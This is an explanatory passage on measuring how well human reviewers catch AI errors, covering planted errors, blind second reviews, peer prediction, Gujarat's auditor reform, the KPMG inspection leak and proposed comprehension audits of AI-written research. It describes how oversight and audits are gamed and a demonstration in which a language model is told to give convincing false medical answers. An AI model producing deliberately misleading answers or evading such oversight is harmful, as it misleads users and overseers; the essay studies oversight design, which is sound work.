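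Analysts still noticed small things. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began to write more messily or with the wrong hand. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together. Two drug analysts who worked near each other received parts of the same sample and saw that their results were almost identical. Another analyst found fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold one. A firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and guessed correctly that it was a test, although she had never examined that gun.

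| Section | Blind samples completed | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3.4%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (10.9%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 (8.8%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12.0%) |
| DNA, phones and video | 30 | 0 |

The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory. That is impressive, but in firearms only 22 of the samples went unrecognised as tests, and by the same arithmetic as before, 22 passes can't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 13%. The standard was also sometimes lenient. An analyst who found no fingerprints on an object passed if they had used the right sequence of techniques.

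The blind cases also exposed handling mistakes that an ordinary skills test would probably have missed. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work on a drug package, and went ahead with an analysis that made the fingerprint work impossible. The laboratory responded by adding a third check. Announced tests don't arrive in the usual packaging with the usual forms, so they give staff little chance to make this kind of mistake.

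For most sections, the supplies cost less than the announced tests that the laboratory also had to buy. The exception was blood, where supplies cost $28,901 in 2018. Labour cost more than supplies. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like theirs, which aimed for about 5% of each section's casework, needs at least two full-time staff.

### What recognition does to the score

Suppose a reviewer recognises a share r of the seeds as tests and always flags those, and that she catches a share q of all other errors. Her score on the seeds will be

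measured catch rate = r + (1 − r)·q.

A reviewer who catches 40% of real errors but recognises half of the planted ones as plants would score 70% on the planted errors. If she recognised only about 6% of them, the rate Houston's analysts reported, she would score 44%, so recognising a few plants inflates the score only slightly.

| Share of seeds she recognises | Score if she really catches 40% of errors |
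|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 6% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 88% |

The damage is worse when reviewers get better at recognising planted errors. If a caseworker starts the year recognising 10% of them and catching 40% of all other errors, including planted ones she doesn't recognise, she scores 46%. If by December she recognises 60% but catches only 30% of the others, she scores 72%. Her manager would see a large improvement while more errors were reaching claimants.

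Recognition also weakens the 59-seed test. A caseworker who recognises half of the seeds can miss 10% of all other errors, planted or real, and still miss only 5% of the seeds. Fifty-nine catches in a row would then show only that she misses fewer than 10% of the errors she doesn't recognise as tests.

An employer can correct for this if it knows r, so it needs reviewers to report the tests they recognise. Houston gave a Starbucks gift card to anyone who correctly identified a blind case, and charged $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts also had to explain their reasons, which helped the quality division fix whatever had given the test away. If one case in 20 was a test, random guessing would have paid only if the card was worth more than about $20. But Hundl and colleagues say the scheme made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Analysts may also have recognised tests without saying so, so 5.9%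 is a minimum.

### Reviewers who compare notes

Reviewers learn to recognise planted errors faster when they share what they know. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, showed that a group of online workers could identify gold questions, which have known answers, by pooling information about the tasks they had seen. Employers have a limited supply of these questions, so they reuse them. The method worked even against various kinds of randomisation and software-generated gold questions.

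In the experiment, Checco and colleagues found that workers spent more time on the questions flagged as tests but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. But workers will usually score higher on questions they give extra attention than on everything else. Reviewers with a heavy quota could also use the flags to save effort on ordinary cases, as the audit teams that Aobdia and Petacchi studied seem to have done when they guessed which audit their firm would inspect.

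Caseworkers in an office of twenty can share this information at lunch. If all of them receive the claim with the March and May dates, the first to spot it can warn the others. Using each seed once, for one person, would prevent that. After its two neighbouring analysts compared results, Houston moved partway towards this by giving similar drug samples to people who did not sit near each other.

New seeds are costly to make by hand. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), a paper on people who label data for language models, describes an earlier method in which software alters old questions to create new ones and people check the changes. A language model could alter old benefit claims in the same way quite cheaply. But reviewers might learn to recognise the pattern of changes, even if they never saw the same claim twice.

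### The leaked inspection list at KPMG

The people who run a test can also leak it. The PCAOB, the audit regulator, found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits by the accounting firm KPMG that it inspected in 2013. In 2015 KPMG hired a PCAOB official who had worked on inspections of KPMG, and he brought confidential plans with him. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order in which KPMG admitted the facts, describes what followed.

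In March 2016 a PCAOB employee who had just missed a promotion rang a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its reports on those audits, but it was still within the 45 days the rules gave auditors to assemble the final file. Senior staff had the working papers for seven banks on the list reviewed and revised. They told colleagues that this was routine for all 35 banks in an internal monitoring programme.

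The inspection results improved greatly. KPMG had often drawn criticism for how it audited the money that banks set aside for bad loans, but in 2016 the inspectors made no comments about the general part of that reserve. They thought two of the revised audits were so good that the PCAOB wanted to learn what had made them successful. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six of them. The replacements were different banks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the firm's auditing had improved far less than its inspection results.

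The scheme ended in 2017, when KPMG obtained another list and one audit partner became suspicious after receiving a warning. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which reported the matter to the regulator. KPMG has since cut the time it allows for locking electronic working papers from 45 days to two business days.

The order also covers cheating in KPMG's internal training exams. Auditors shared answers, and some found they could lower the pass mark by editing the exam's web link. Some passed with fewer than 25% of their answers correct.

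Nobody planted errors in these audits, but an office that tests its reviewers with planted errors could lose control of the list in the same way. An office auditing past decisions can reduce the risk by choosing which ones to check only after reviewers can no longer edit them. Planted errors have to exist before the reviewer sees them, so the office has to limit who knows about them instead. The list is especially vulnerable if the people who know report to a manager whose own results depend on the scores.

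### False alarms and the frequency of errors

A reviewer can have a good catch rate and still raise many false alarms. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 AI decisions are wrong. One caseworker catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions, so she flags 16 errors and about 20 correct decisions. Her colleague catches 90% of the errors but wrongly flags 15% of the correct decisions, so he flags 18 errors and 147 correct decisions. He would score better on planted errors, although nearly nine in ten of his flags are mistakes, and each mistake may delay somebody's benefits.

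Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms at the airport. The software recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained a large bottle or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Some airport systems avoid this problem by showing prepared images of whole bags, including harmless ones. An office could likewise plant decisions it has confirmed are correct, or arrange a blind second review of a sample of flagged claims.

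Seeds also change how often reviewers encounter errors. People are more likely to miss something they rarely see, and airports use planted threats partly to counter this. At Buser's airport, planted threats appeared in 2.9% of bags. Suppose an AI gets 0.5% of claims wrong and a caseworker reviews 100 claims a day. She would normally meet one real error every two days. With two seeds a day, she meets five errors in the same period, four of them planted. She will probably look more carefully, which is a benefit, but her measured catch rate applies only while the seeding continues. If the office stops seeding after a month, her catch rate may fall again, and the office will no longer be measuring it.

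Planting errors more often may make reviewers suspicious of correct decisions. Hunter and colleagues worry that after a drill, users will reject good advice or turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend telling users after each drill that the AI is fallible but still useful.

Buser and colleagues mention an opposite danger, that screeners who only ever encounter planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that no threat was planted there. A caseworker who expects every error to be a test could report a wrong date, learn that it wasn't planted, and conclude that she had misread the file. The office should treat her report as more urgent than a correctly flagged planted error, because it involves a real claimant.

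### Seeds that differ from the AI's own errors

A seeded test measures how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. Suppose caseworkers catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. If 80% of the planted errors are obvious, the measured catch rate will be 78%. If only 30% of the AI's own errors are obvious, caseworkers will catch 48% of them. This gap appears even if no caseworker can tell which errors were planted.

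If the office knows how common each type of error is in the AI's work, it can adjust for this by recording results separately for each type and weighting them by frequency. In this example, that would lower the estimate to 48%. However, the office would need enough planted errors of every type, and the subtle ones take the most effort to make.

Hunter and colleagues suggest having a language model produce the mistakes. In their demonstration, GPT-4o mini was told to give a false answer to a medical question with a short, convincing explanation, and it attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition. This takes much less work than writing errors by hand. However, a model told to mislead may make different mistakes than it would in ordinary use, where it might misread a scanned date or leave out a document. The planted errors could be easier to catch than real ones, or harder because the model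 was told to be convincing.

Reviewers also learn from the seeds they see. If an office always plants wrong dates, its caseworkers will check dates more carefully. With limited time for each claim, they may then check incomes less, and their seed scores will rise while income errors get through.

The most realistic planted errors are probably copies of errors the AI has made, which an office can collect from successful appeals and second reviews. These are still a biased sample, because they include only errors that somebody found. When the developer updates the AI, some of the old errors will disappear and new kinds may take their place, so the office has to collect fresh examples before it can say much about how well its reviewers oversee the new version.

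## Independent second reviews and who appoints the checker

Planted errors may differ from the AI's own, so an office also needs to know how its reviewers handled real cases. It can find out through blind second reviews, in which another caseworker independently decides a sample of the same claims. This avoids having to invent errors, but because nobody knows the right answers in advance, the office at first learns only whether the two caseworkers agree.

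### How a blind second review works

Tuberculosis laboratories in Uganda use a simple form of independent second review, which *Impact of randomized blinded rechecking program* describes. A technician examines a sputum smear under a microscope and records whether it contains the bacteria. A supervisor visits every quarter and selects ten slides from the laboratory's register, picking the first at random and the rest at fixed intervals down the list. Using the register instead of the slide box presumably stops a laboratory from influencing the sample by leaving slides out. A second examiner then receives the slides and their identification numbers, but not the technician's results.

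*Decentralization of Acid Fast Bacilli(AFB) External Quality Assurance Using Blind Rechecking* describes how Ethiopia's programme settles disagreements. If the second reading of a slide differs from the first, a quality officer sends the slide to a senior expert. If that expert agrees with the second reader, the result they share stands. Otherwise a third expert reads the slide, and any two matching expert readings decide the result. Staff then visit the laboratory to look for the cause, which may be a poor microscope or a faded slide rather than a careless technician. If the original result was wrong, they tell the patient's doctor.

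A benefits office could copy most of this. It would draw the sample after caseworkers can no longer edit their decisions, and give the second caseworker the evidence without the first caseworker's decision or reasons. It should probably hide the AI's recommendation too. In the heart-sound trial, physicians often abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's advice, and a second reviewer who sees the same advice may make the same mistake.

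Hiding the first decision changes what second reviewers do. In English breast screening, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, and if they disagree about recalling her for tests, a third reader or a group decides. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared blinded and unblinded second readings of 1.1 million women's mammograms. When the first reader had recommended a recall, blinded second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time and unblinded ones 33.0%. Unblinded readers therefore probably agreed to some recalls that a third reader should have examined. When the first reader had not recommended a recall, blinding made almost no difference.

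The effect on patients is less clear. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women with blinded second readings and 0.86% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Slightly fewer women were recalled after blinded readings, but first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. The second reader can't have influenced the first, so the screening centres must have differed in other ways.

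An independent second opinion can also add false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not.

### What agreement can show

Suppose a second caseworker reviews a sample of claims blind and finds 15 errors by the AI, nine of which the first caseworker had caught. The first caseworker's estimated catch rate is 9/15, or 60%. With so few errors, a 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 32% to 84%.

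The comparison also assumes that the errors the second caseworker found are typical of all the errors in the sample. Suppose the sample contained 40 errors, but 20 were impossible for either caseworker to spot because the screen showed the AI's summary and not the payslips. If the first caseworker caught 12 errors, her true catch rate was 30%, but the comparison would still give 60%. To reveal the problem, the office would have to give someone the payslips, because a third caseworker with the same screen would miss the same 20 errors.

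A shared AI assistant creates the same kind of blind spot. If both caseworkers accept the same chatbot's answers, they will agree almost every time, including when the chatbot is wrong.

### Paying reviewers to agree

An office with few experts might reward caseworkers for agreeing with each other, an approach known as *peer prediction*. In the simplest version, two people decide the same claim separately and both earn a bonus if their decisions match. A caseworker who expects her colleague to read the claim has a good reason to read it too. But if she expects him to approve everything, she has a good reason to do the same, since both would then earn the bonus on every claim.

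More elaborate schemes subtract the agreement expected by chance, so approving everything earns nothing. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why this isn't enough. In their main example, students grade each other's essays. If they all grade by length, which they can see at a glance, the grades will vary from essay to essay, but the students will still agree on each one. Caseworkers could do the same by rejecting every claim with a thick file.

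Gao and colleagues prove that a payment rule based only on people's reports, and designed without knowing how careful judgements are distributed, cannot guarantee that careful, honest reporting is the most rewarding option for everyone. When careful reading takes effort, there are always situations in which everyone would do better by using the low-effort cue. In some experiments with peer prediction, people reported truthfully, but in another they colluded on uninformative answers.

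A chatbot differs from most low-effort cues because the employer can consult it too. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to score only the agreement that the chatbot's answers don't explain. The employer runs the chatbot on the cases and groups them by its answer. Within each group, the employer measures how often two people agree on the same case, then subtracts how often one person's answer on one case matches the other's answer on a different case.

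If the chatbot would approve 100 claims, ten of them wrongly, two perfect caseworkers would both reject those ten. They would agree on every claim, but if the office compared their decisions on different claims, the decisions would match only about 82% of the time. Their score is the difference, 18 points. A caseworker who copies the chatbot would approve all 100. Her decisions would match a perfect colleague's 90% of the time whether the office compared the same claims or different ones, so she would score zero.

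The score becomes less useful as the chatbot improves. If only two of the 100 approvals are wrong, two perfect caseworkers would score about 4 points. In a small sample, that would be hard to tell from zero. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats. It worked fairly well against people who copied some of their answers, provided the employer used the same model as the cheats. They warn that catching someone who does the work and then deliberately mixes in the AI's answers may require many checks against the truth.

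### Occasional checks against the truth

Gao and colleagues recommend dropping the payments for agreement altogether. A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grades a random few of the essays, and students earn a reward for matching those grades. For all their other grading they receive a fixed amount. In a simple version of their model, reading becomes worthwhile when the share of checked decisions reaches

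p = c / (R × d),

where c is what the effort of reading costs the reviewer, R is the reward for matching the trusted decision, and d is how much reading raises her chance of matching it.

Suppose a caseworker values the effort of reading a claim at 20 cents and earns $20 for each checked decision that matches the expert's. Copying a chatbot would give her an 85% chance of a match, and reading the claim raises that to 95%. The office then has to check 10% of her decisions for reading to be worth her effort.

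Adding a bonus for agreeing with colleagues makes the checks less effective. Suppose the office pays a reviewer $1 for matching a colleague on every unchecked claim, and all her colleagues copy the chatbot. If she reads instead of copying it, and her mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, she would lose the bonus on about 18.5% of those claims. The office would now have to check nearly 18% of her decisions to make reading worthwhile. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, none of the general-purpose peer-prediction schemes they knew of requires fewer checks than using checks alone.

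The proof counts only the checks, not the cost of the rewards, so it suits grades better than wages. Like paying for accuracy, the formula works poorly when the chatbot is very good. If reading adds only one percentage point to accuracy, the office in this example would have to check every decision. The office also needs an evaluator it can trust, which depends partly on who chooses and pays that person.

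### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it hardly used the reports because it thought they were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably reported readings they hadn't taken.

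Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
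| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat measurements, or *back-checks* | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely readings matched the back-checks |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the second year, they also measured pollution at some plants in the existing system, without telling the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

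Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, audit readings were 29 percentage points more likely than back-check readings to show compliance.

The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors still placing 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems were 18 points less likely to report a compliant reading at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms.

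About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the comparison group, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the 0.21 estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

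### Why the reports changed

Under the old system, an auditor could lose a client by reporting high pollution and win new ones by being known as lenient. Random assignment removed both incentives, because plants could no longer choose or dismiss their auditors. The central pool made the fee independent of the result and large enough to cover the measurements. The back-checks gave auditors a reason to take those measurements instead of inventing the numbers and keeping the larger fee.

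Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They doubt that some of these measures would work alone. Back-checks, for example, would be a weak deterrent if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more business.

The accuracy pay started a year after the other reforms, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the accuracy pay began. No group had the other reforms without the accuracy pay in the second year, so something else could have caused the jump.

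In 2015 Gujarat changed its rules so that software assigned auditors to plants at random, and neither the auditors nor the regulator could choose who audited a plant. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work.

A company that hires a consultancy to re-review its AI-assisted decisions, and can replace it next year, recreates the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old system. The conflict is weaker when the second reviewer is a salaried colleague, but he may not want to embarrass a friend or a manager who championed the AI. Having someone outside the team assign reviewers at random would help with that, but not with the harder problem that a second caseworker often has only another opinion to offer, whereas Gujarat's back-checkers could measure the smoke again.

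### Who checks the second reviewer

If a second reviewer can be careless or biased, somebody may have to check her too. In Ethiopia's tuberculosis programme, hospitals recheck slides from health centres, and regional laboratories recheck the hospitals. At the top of the chain, a national institute tests the regional laboratories with prepared panels of slides instead of rechecking patients' slides.

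Extra layers of review can add little work. If an office re-reviews 5% of 10,000 decisions, then 5% of those re-reviews, and so on, it adds about 526 reviews, or 5.3%. But the second round of re-reviews covers only 25 cases, too few to judge any individual's work well. Those reviewers can also repeat earlier reviewers' mistakes if everyone has the same training and sees the same screen.

Gao and colleagues describe a related scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues, in which trusted evaluators check the top layer of student graders and each lower layer earns rewards for agreeing with the layer above. In theory, this makes honest grading the only stable outcome if the top layer has strong enough incentives and every student knows which layer they are in.

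An office can stop adding layers of review once it compares reviews with something other than an opinion, such as a tax record that neither the AI nor the first two reviewers saw. Seeded errors can serve the same purpose for second reviewers. If no such record exists, the office can at least choose a final checker who gains nothing from either answer. The engineering colleges that back-checked plants in Gujarat, for example, were certified for a different class of plant, so they would not need work from the plants they checked.

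### Examining people on work they approved

Repeating a review is harder when the reviewer approved months of work by AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that independent auditors question the people responsible for such work to check whether they understand it.

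The auditors would choose pieces of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, some at random and others because of warning signs. They would study the code and results before telling the team. The team would then have to attend an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. They could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Someone on the team would have to explain each important part of the design, code and process, though nobody would have to explain neural network behavior that the field doesn't understand.

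The possible grades are a pass, a conditional pass and a failure. After a failure, the company would pause every release that depends on the work until the team fixed the problem. Repeated failures could suspend a whole unit's permission to release. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the pause would continue during the appeal.

Teams might cram for the examination, so Bodkin and colleagues would give little notice, ask follow-up questions, and require people to disclose anything they learned after approving the work. They also want to protect people from punishment so that they admit what they don't know. That may be difficult when one person's admission could delay a release that hundreds of colleagues are waiting for.

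They see the same conflict of interest that existed in Gujarat, since auditors may depend on AI companies for income or continued access. The strongest remedy they suggest is a legal requirement for outside audits by auditors the company does not choose. Few leading AI companies exist at present, and few organisations can audit them, so there would be few auditors and companies to match at random.

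Nobody has yet piloted these audits. Their main advantage over a written sign-off is that an auditor can ask questions the team did not prepare for. But a researcher who understands a change well enough to explain its design could still have missed a bug.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining scrutiny in prominent open-source AI projects. By mid-2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had per thousand lines in early 2024. For code with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%. Regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before, spread over more lines.

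### Gaming a series of audits

Even an independent auditor can miss problems if the audited party knows when the audits will happen. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate this with an organisation that reports a figure about its own system in each of 12 rounds. The benchmark models audited organisations, not individual reviewers.

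In one test, the organisation overstates its figure by five percentage points, but only in rounds when it knows there will be no audit. The auditor never catches it under any of the five audit policies. When the auditor keeps a random schedule of four audits private, the organisation has to either overstate the figure every time or guess which rounds are safe. The auditor catches both tactics in all 30 simulations, on average by about the second or third round.

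More frequent audits do not help against an organisation that supplies too little evidence. The auditor in the benchmark allows for sampling error, and flags a report only if it differs from the truth by more than

1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

where m is the reported share and n is the number of cases behind it. With 1,000 cases and a share of 50%, the margin is 3.1 points, so the auditor would flag a five-point exaggeration. With 100 cases the margin is 9.8 points, and the same exaggeration passes every time. A minimum of 500 cases catches this at the first audit, though it would also flag an honest organisation that had only 100 cases.

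Burnat and Davidson's simulated organisations have nothing to gain or lose, and the pair chose the numbers to make each tactic work. Their results show what a given audit rule would miss, but not how often anyone would exploit that gap. A caseworker could also withhold evidence on a small scale. If she knew her office never re-reviews claims with incomplete files, she could leave a document out of the files she had skimmed.

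## What reviewers are told and what a bad score costs them

The auditor in Burnat and Davidson's simulation caught more exaggeration by keeping its schedule private. An employer could go further and not tell reviewers how it scores them. The employer also has to decide what happens to reviewers who score low. A reviewer who fears losing her job over a low score has more reason to try to raise it, either by checking the AI's work more carefully or by gaming the scoring.

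### Hiding the weights

Suppose a benefits office plants two kinds of error, wrong dates and wrong incomes, and awards points for catching them. A caseworker has ten spare hours a month for closer checking. She is quicker with dates, so she earns 10 points an hour checking dates and 8 points an hour checking incomes. If every point pays $1, she will spend all ten hours on dates and earn $100, and wrong incomes will get through.

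The office could pay her $1.25 a point for incomes, so that an hour on either dates or incomes earns her $10. But a colleague who is quicker with incomes would then check nothing else, and the office doesn't know who is quicker at what. Letting people choose between two pay schemes doesn't help either. She would pick the one meant for her colleague, which pays $1.25 a point for dates, and earn $125 from dates alone. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) prove in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* that when each point earns a fixed amount and workers know the rates in advance, no choice of schemes will get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

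Their remedy is to make the pay rates uncertain. The office could announce that it will flip a coin at the end of the month to choose one of the two kinds of error, then pay $2 a point for that kind and nothing for the other.

| How she spends ten hours | Pay if dates come up | Pay if incomes come up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on dates | $200 | $0 | $100 |
| Half on each | $100 | $80 | $90 |

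A cautious caseworker will give up $10 on average to avoid the risk of earning nothing, so she checks both. A caseworker who cares only about average pay will still check only dates. The scheme therefore depends on reviewers disliking risk and knowing something about their own strengths that the employer doesn't, and on the employer strongly preferring balanced work. If any of these conditions fails, Ederer and colleagues show that known rates do better, because people want higher pay to put up with uncertainty. Uncertain rates do better in some other cases, such as when workers only slightly prefer one task.

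This result is theoretical, but the gaming it addresses happens in practice. Ederer and colleagues describe how American law schools responded to a magazine ranking whose formula was published. Some cut full-time places to raise their median entrance score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

Ederer and colleagues accept that a more complicated formula, announced in advance, could get the same effort for less money, but they think workers would struggle to understand it. In the caseworker's example, a fairly simple formula would work. If the office paid $2 a point on the lower of her two scores, she would earn most by scoring about 44 on each, and she would know how her pay was calculated. If the office planted only a few errors, however, the lower score would partly reflect bad luck.

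When caseworkers don't know how heavily each of two measures will count, they spread their effort across both, which helps only if both are hard to fake. If a coin flip chose between review time and the length of written reasons, a cautious caseworker might leave claims open longer and also paste in longer reasons.

### When to announce what will be tested

In that model the employer measures both tasks, but an office may be able to test for only some of the errors it cares about. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asks when to announce what will be tested, and compares the problem to deterring speeding. Suppose police can watch only a tenth of a road. If the fine is too small for a one-in-ten risk to deter anyone, hidden patrols won't slow traffic anywhere, but announced patrols will at least slow it on that tenth.

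Suppose the office can plant only one kind of error each month and pays $100 to anyone who catches every planted error. An experienced caseworker would want at least $40 a month to check closely for one kind of error, and a trainee would want at least $70. If the office doesn't reveal which kind it planted, checking for one kind gives either of them a 50% chance of the bonus, worth $50 on average.

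| | Topic kept secret | Office announces dates |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced caseworker | Checks dates and incomes | Checks dates only |
| Trainee | Checks neither | Checks dates only |

Lazear concludes that people who find the material hard to learn should be told exactly what the test requires. In this example, secrecy works better for the experienced caseworker. The result assumes that the employer can test only a few topics and, as Ederer and colleagues point out, that workers have no private knowledge of their own abilities. It also depends on the size of the reward. With a bonus of $150, a 50% chance of earning it would be worth $75, and the trainee would check both kinds even if the topic were secret.

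Keeping the scoring rule secret has drawbacks that these models mostly leave out. A caseworker who hears only that she scored 61 doesn't know whether to look harder at dates or at incomes, and she can't contest a mistake in a calculation she can't see. She will probably also guess at the rule, and may guess badly. Almog's freelancers guessed that using the AI would make them look weak even though they knew the official rule, and a secret rule leaves more room for such guesses.

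An employer can avoid some of these problems by explaining the rules and hiding only the result of the random selection. The coin-flip scheme works even if everyone knows how it operates. Reviewers can know that the office plants errors, what kinds it plants and how it scores them, as long as they can't tell which claims are tests. Some reviewers would still find the coin flip unfair, because the caseworker who split her time evenly would earn $100 or $80 for the same work, depending on the flip.

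### Watching pilots without judging them

Airlines have long used *line checks*, in which an examiner joins an ordinary flight to assess the pilots. In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots were using their new teamwork training, but its managers doubted that they could find out from line checks. Researchers at the University of Texas helped Delta put observers in the cockpit's spare seat to record what crews did without assessing anyone. This practice grew into the *line operations safety audit*, or LOSA.

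Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, describe how the method protects pilots. Observers don't record names, dates or flight numbers. A crew can refuse an observer, and if many crews do, the airline should suspend the project because its pilots don't trust it. Managers and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations for discipline. After more than 2,200 flights, the organisation that runs these audits knew of no pilot disciplined by an airline for something an observer saw.

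In *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that pilots' shortcuts rarely show up in a line check, when crews usually fly "by the book". It warns that pilots who suspect management of spying will give an "angel" performance during an audit too. The FAA recommends waiting at least a year after a major accident before starting an audit, because pilots are too sensitive to observation until then.

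LOSA observers do see pilots break rules on purpose. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that, across thousands of these flights, crews that deliberately departed from procedure were two to three times as likely to make other, unintentional errors or to mishandle a threat to safety. An airline could hardly learn this from flights on which everyone is careful to follow the rules. But none of these accounts compares the same crews observed with and without the threat of a penalty, so it is unclear how much crews hide because of that threat.

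Continental Airlines used the results of a 1996 audit to make changes across the company, including a course on managing errors for every pilot. By its next audit in 2000, landing approaches that failed to meet its stability criteria had fallen by 70%. The airline's own manager of human factors training reported that figure, which reflects all the changes together. It supports the claim that honest data can be useful more strongly than the claim that removing penalties makes people fly more safely.

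Anonymous results can also reveal causes that individual scores would hide. In the FAA's example, an error made by 5% of crews may be a problem with those crews, but an error made by 50% is probably a problem with the procedure. A benefits office that found half its caseworkers skipping the same document should check its software and quotas before blaming anyone.

### Radiologists who stopped grading each other

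Radiology departments traditionally check quality by having doctors re-read a sample of their colleagues' scans and grade any disagreement by how serious it is. Doctors may not want to give a colleague a bad grade. RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018), a report from a radiology society's annual meeting, describes a department where this system produced a discrepancy rate of 1%. Dr Broder, who worked there, kept finding mistakes of her own that nobody had pointed out, so she knew the true rate was higher.

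Many American departments have since moved to *peer learning*. Radiologists submit cases others could learn from, including impressive catches, and the department discusses them without grades or names. *Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes the change at a hospital network in Philadelphia, where graded review produced five significant discrepancies in 2018 and peer learning produced 416 cases in 2019.

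The real increase in reported errors was smaller than those figures suggest. Of the 416 cases, 146 were praise for a good call. The 2019 figure also included minor errors, which the 2018 figure left out. The department had asked each radiologist for at least two submissions a month, which may also have contributed, although they averaged only about 1.4. But *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* (Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar change elsewhere. Submissions rose from 3 a month to 36, and the number of radiologists taking part each month rose from 5 to 35.

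Neither study measured whether radiologists missed less on patients' scans, so the increase in reports doesn't show that they did. Peer learning also makes this harder to measure, because doctors choose which cases to submit and nobody can calculate an error rate from those cases. The departments may not have lost much, however. According to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, graded review very rarely identified a poorly performing radiologist.

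Reviewers also have to believe the promise of no penalty. Several of the Philadelphia radiologists worried that the richer data would end up in their performance reviews, until the department head assured them it would not. Reviewers of AI have at least as much reason to worry, since software can log everything they do and a new manager could use the logs differently.

### What the factory workers were hiding

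Workers may also hide methods that help their employer. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see every production line across an open floor. Three students took jobs on the lines without revealing that they were researchers. Their co-workers taught them faster ways to do their tasks and told them to switch to the official method whenever a manager or customer came near.

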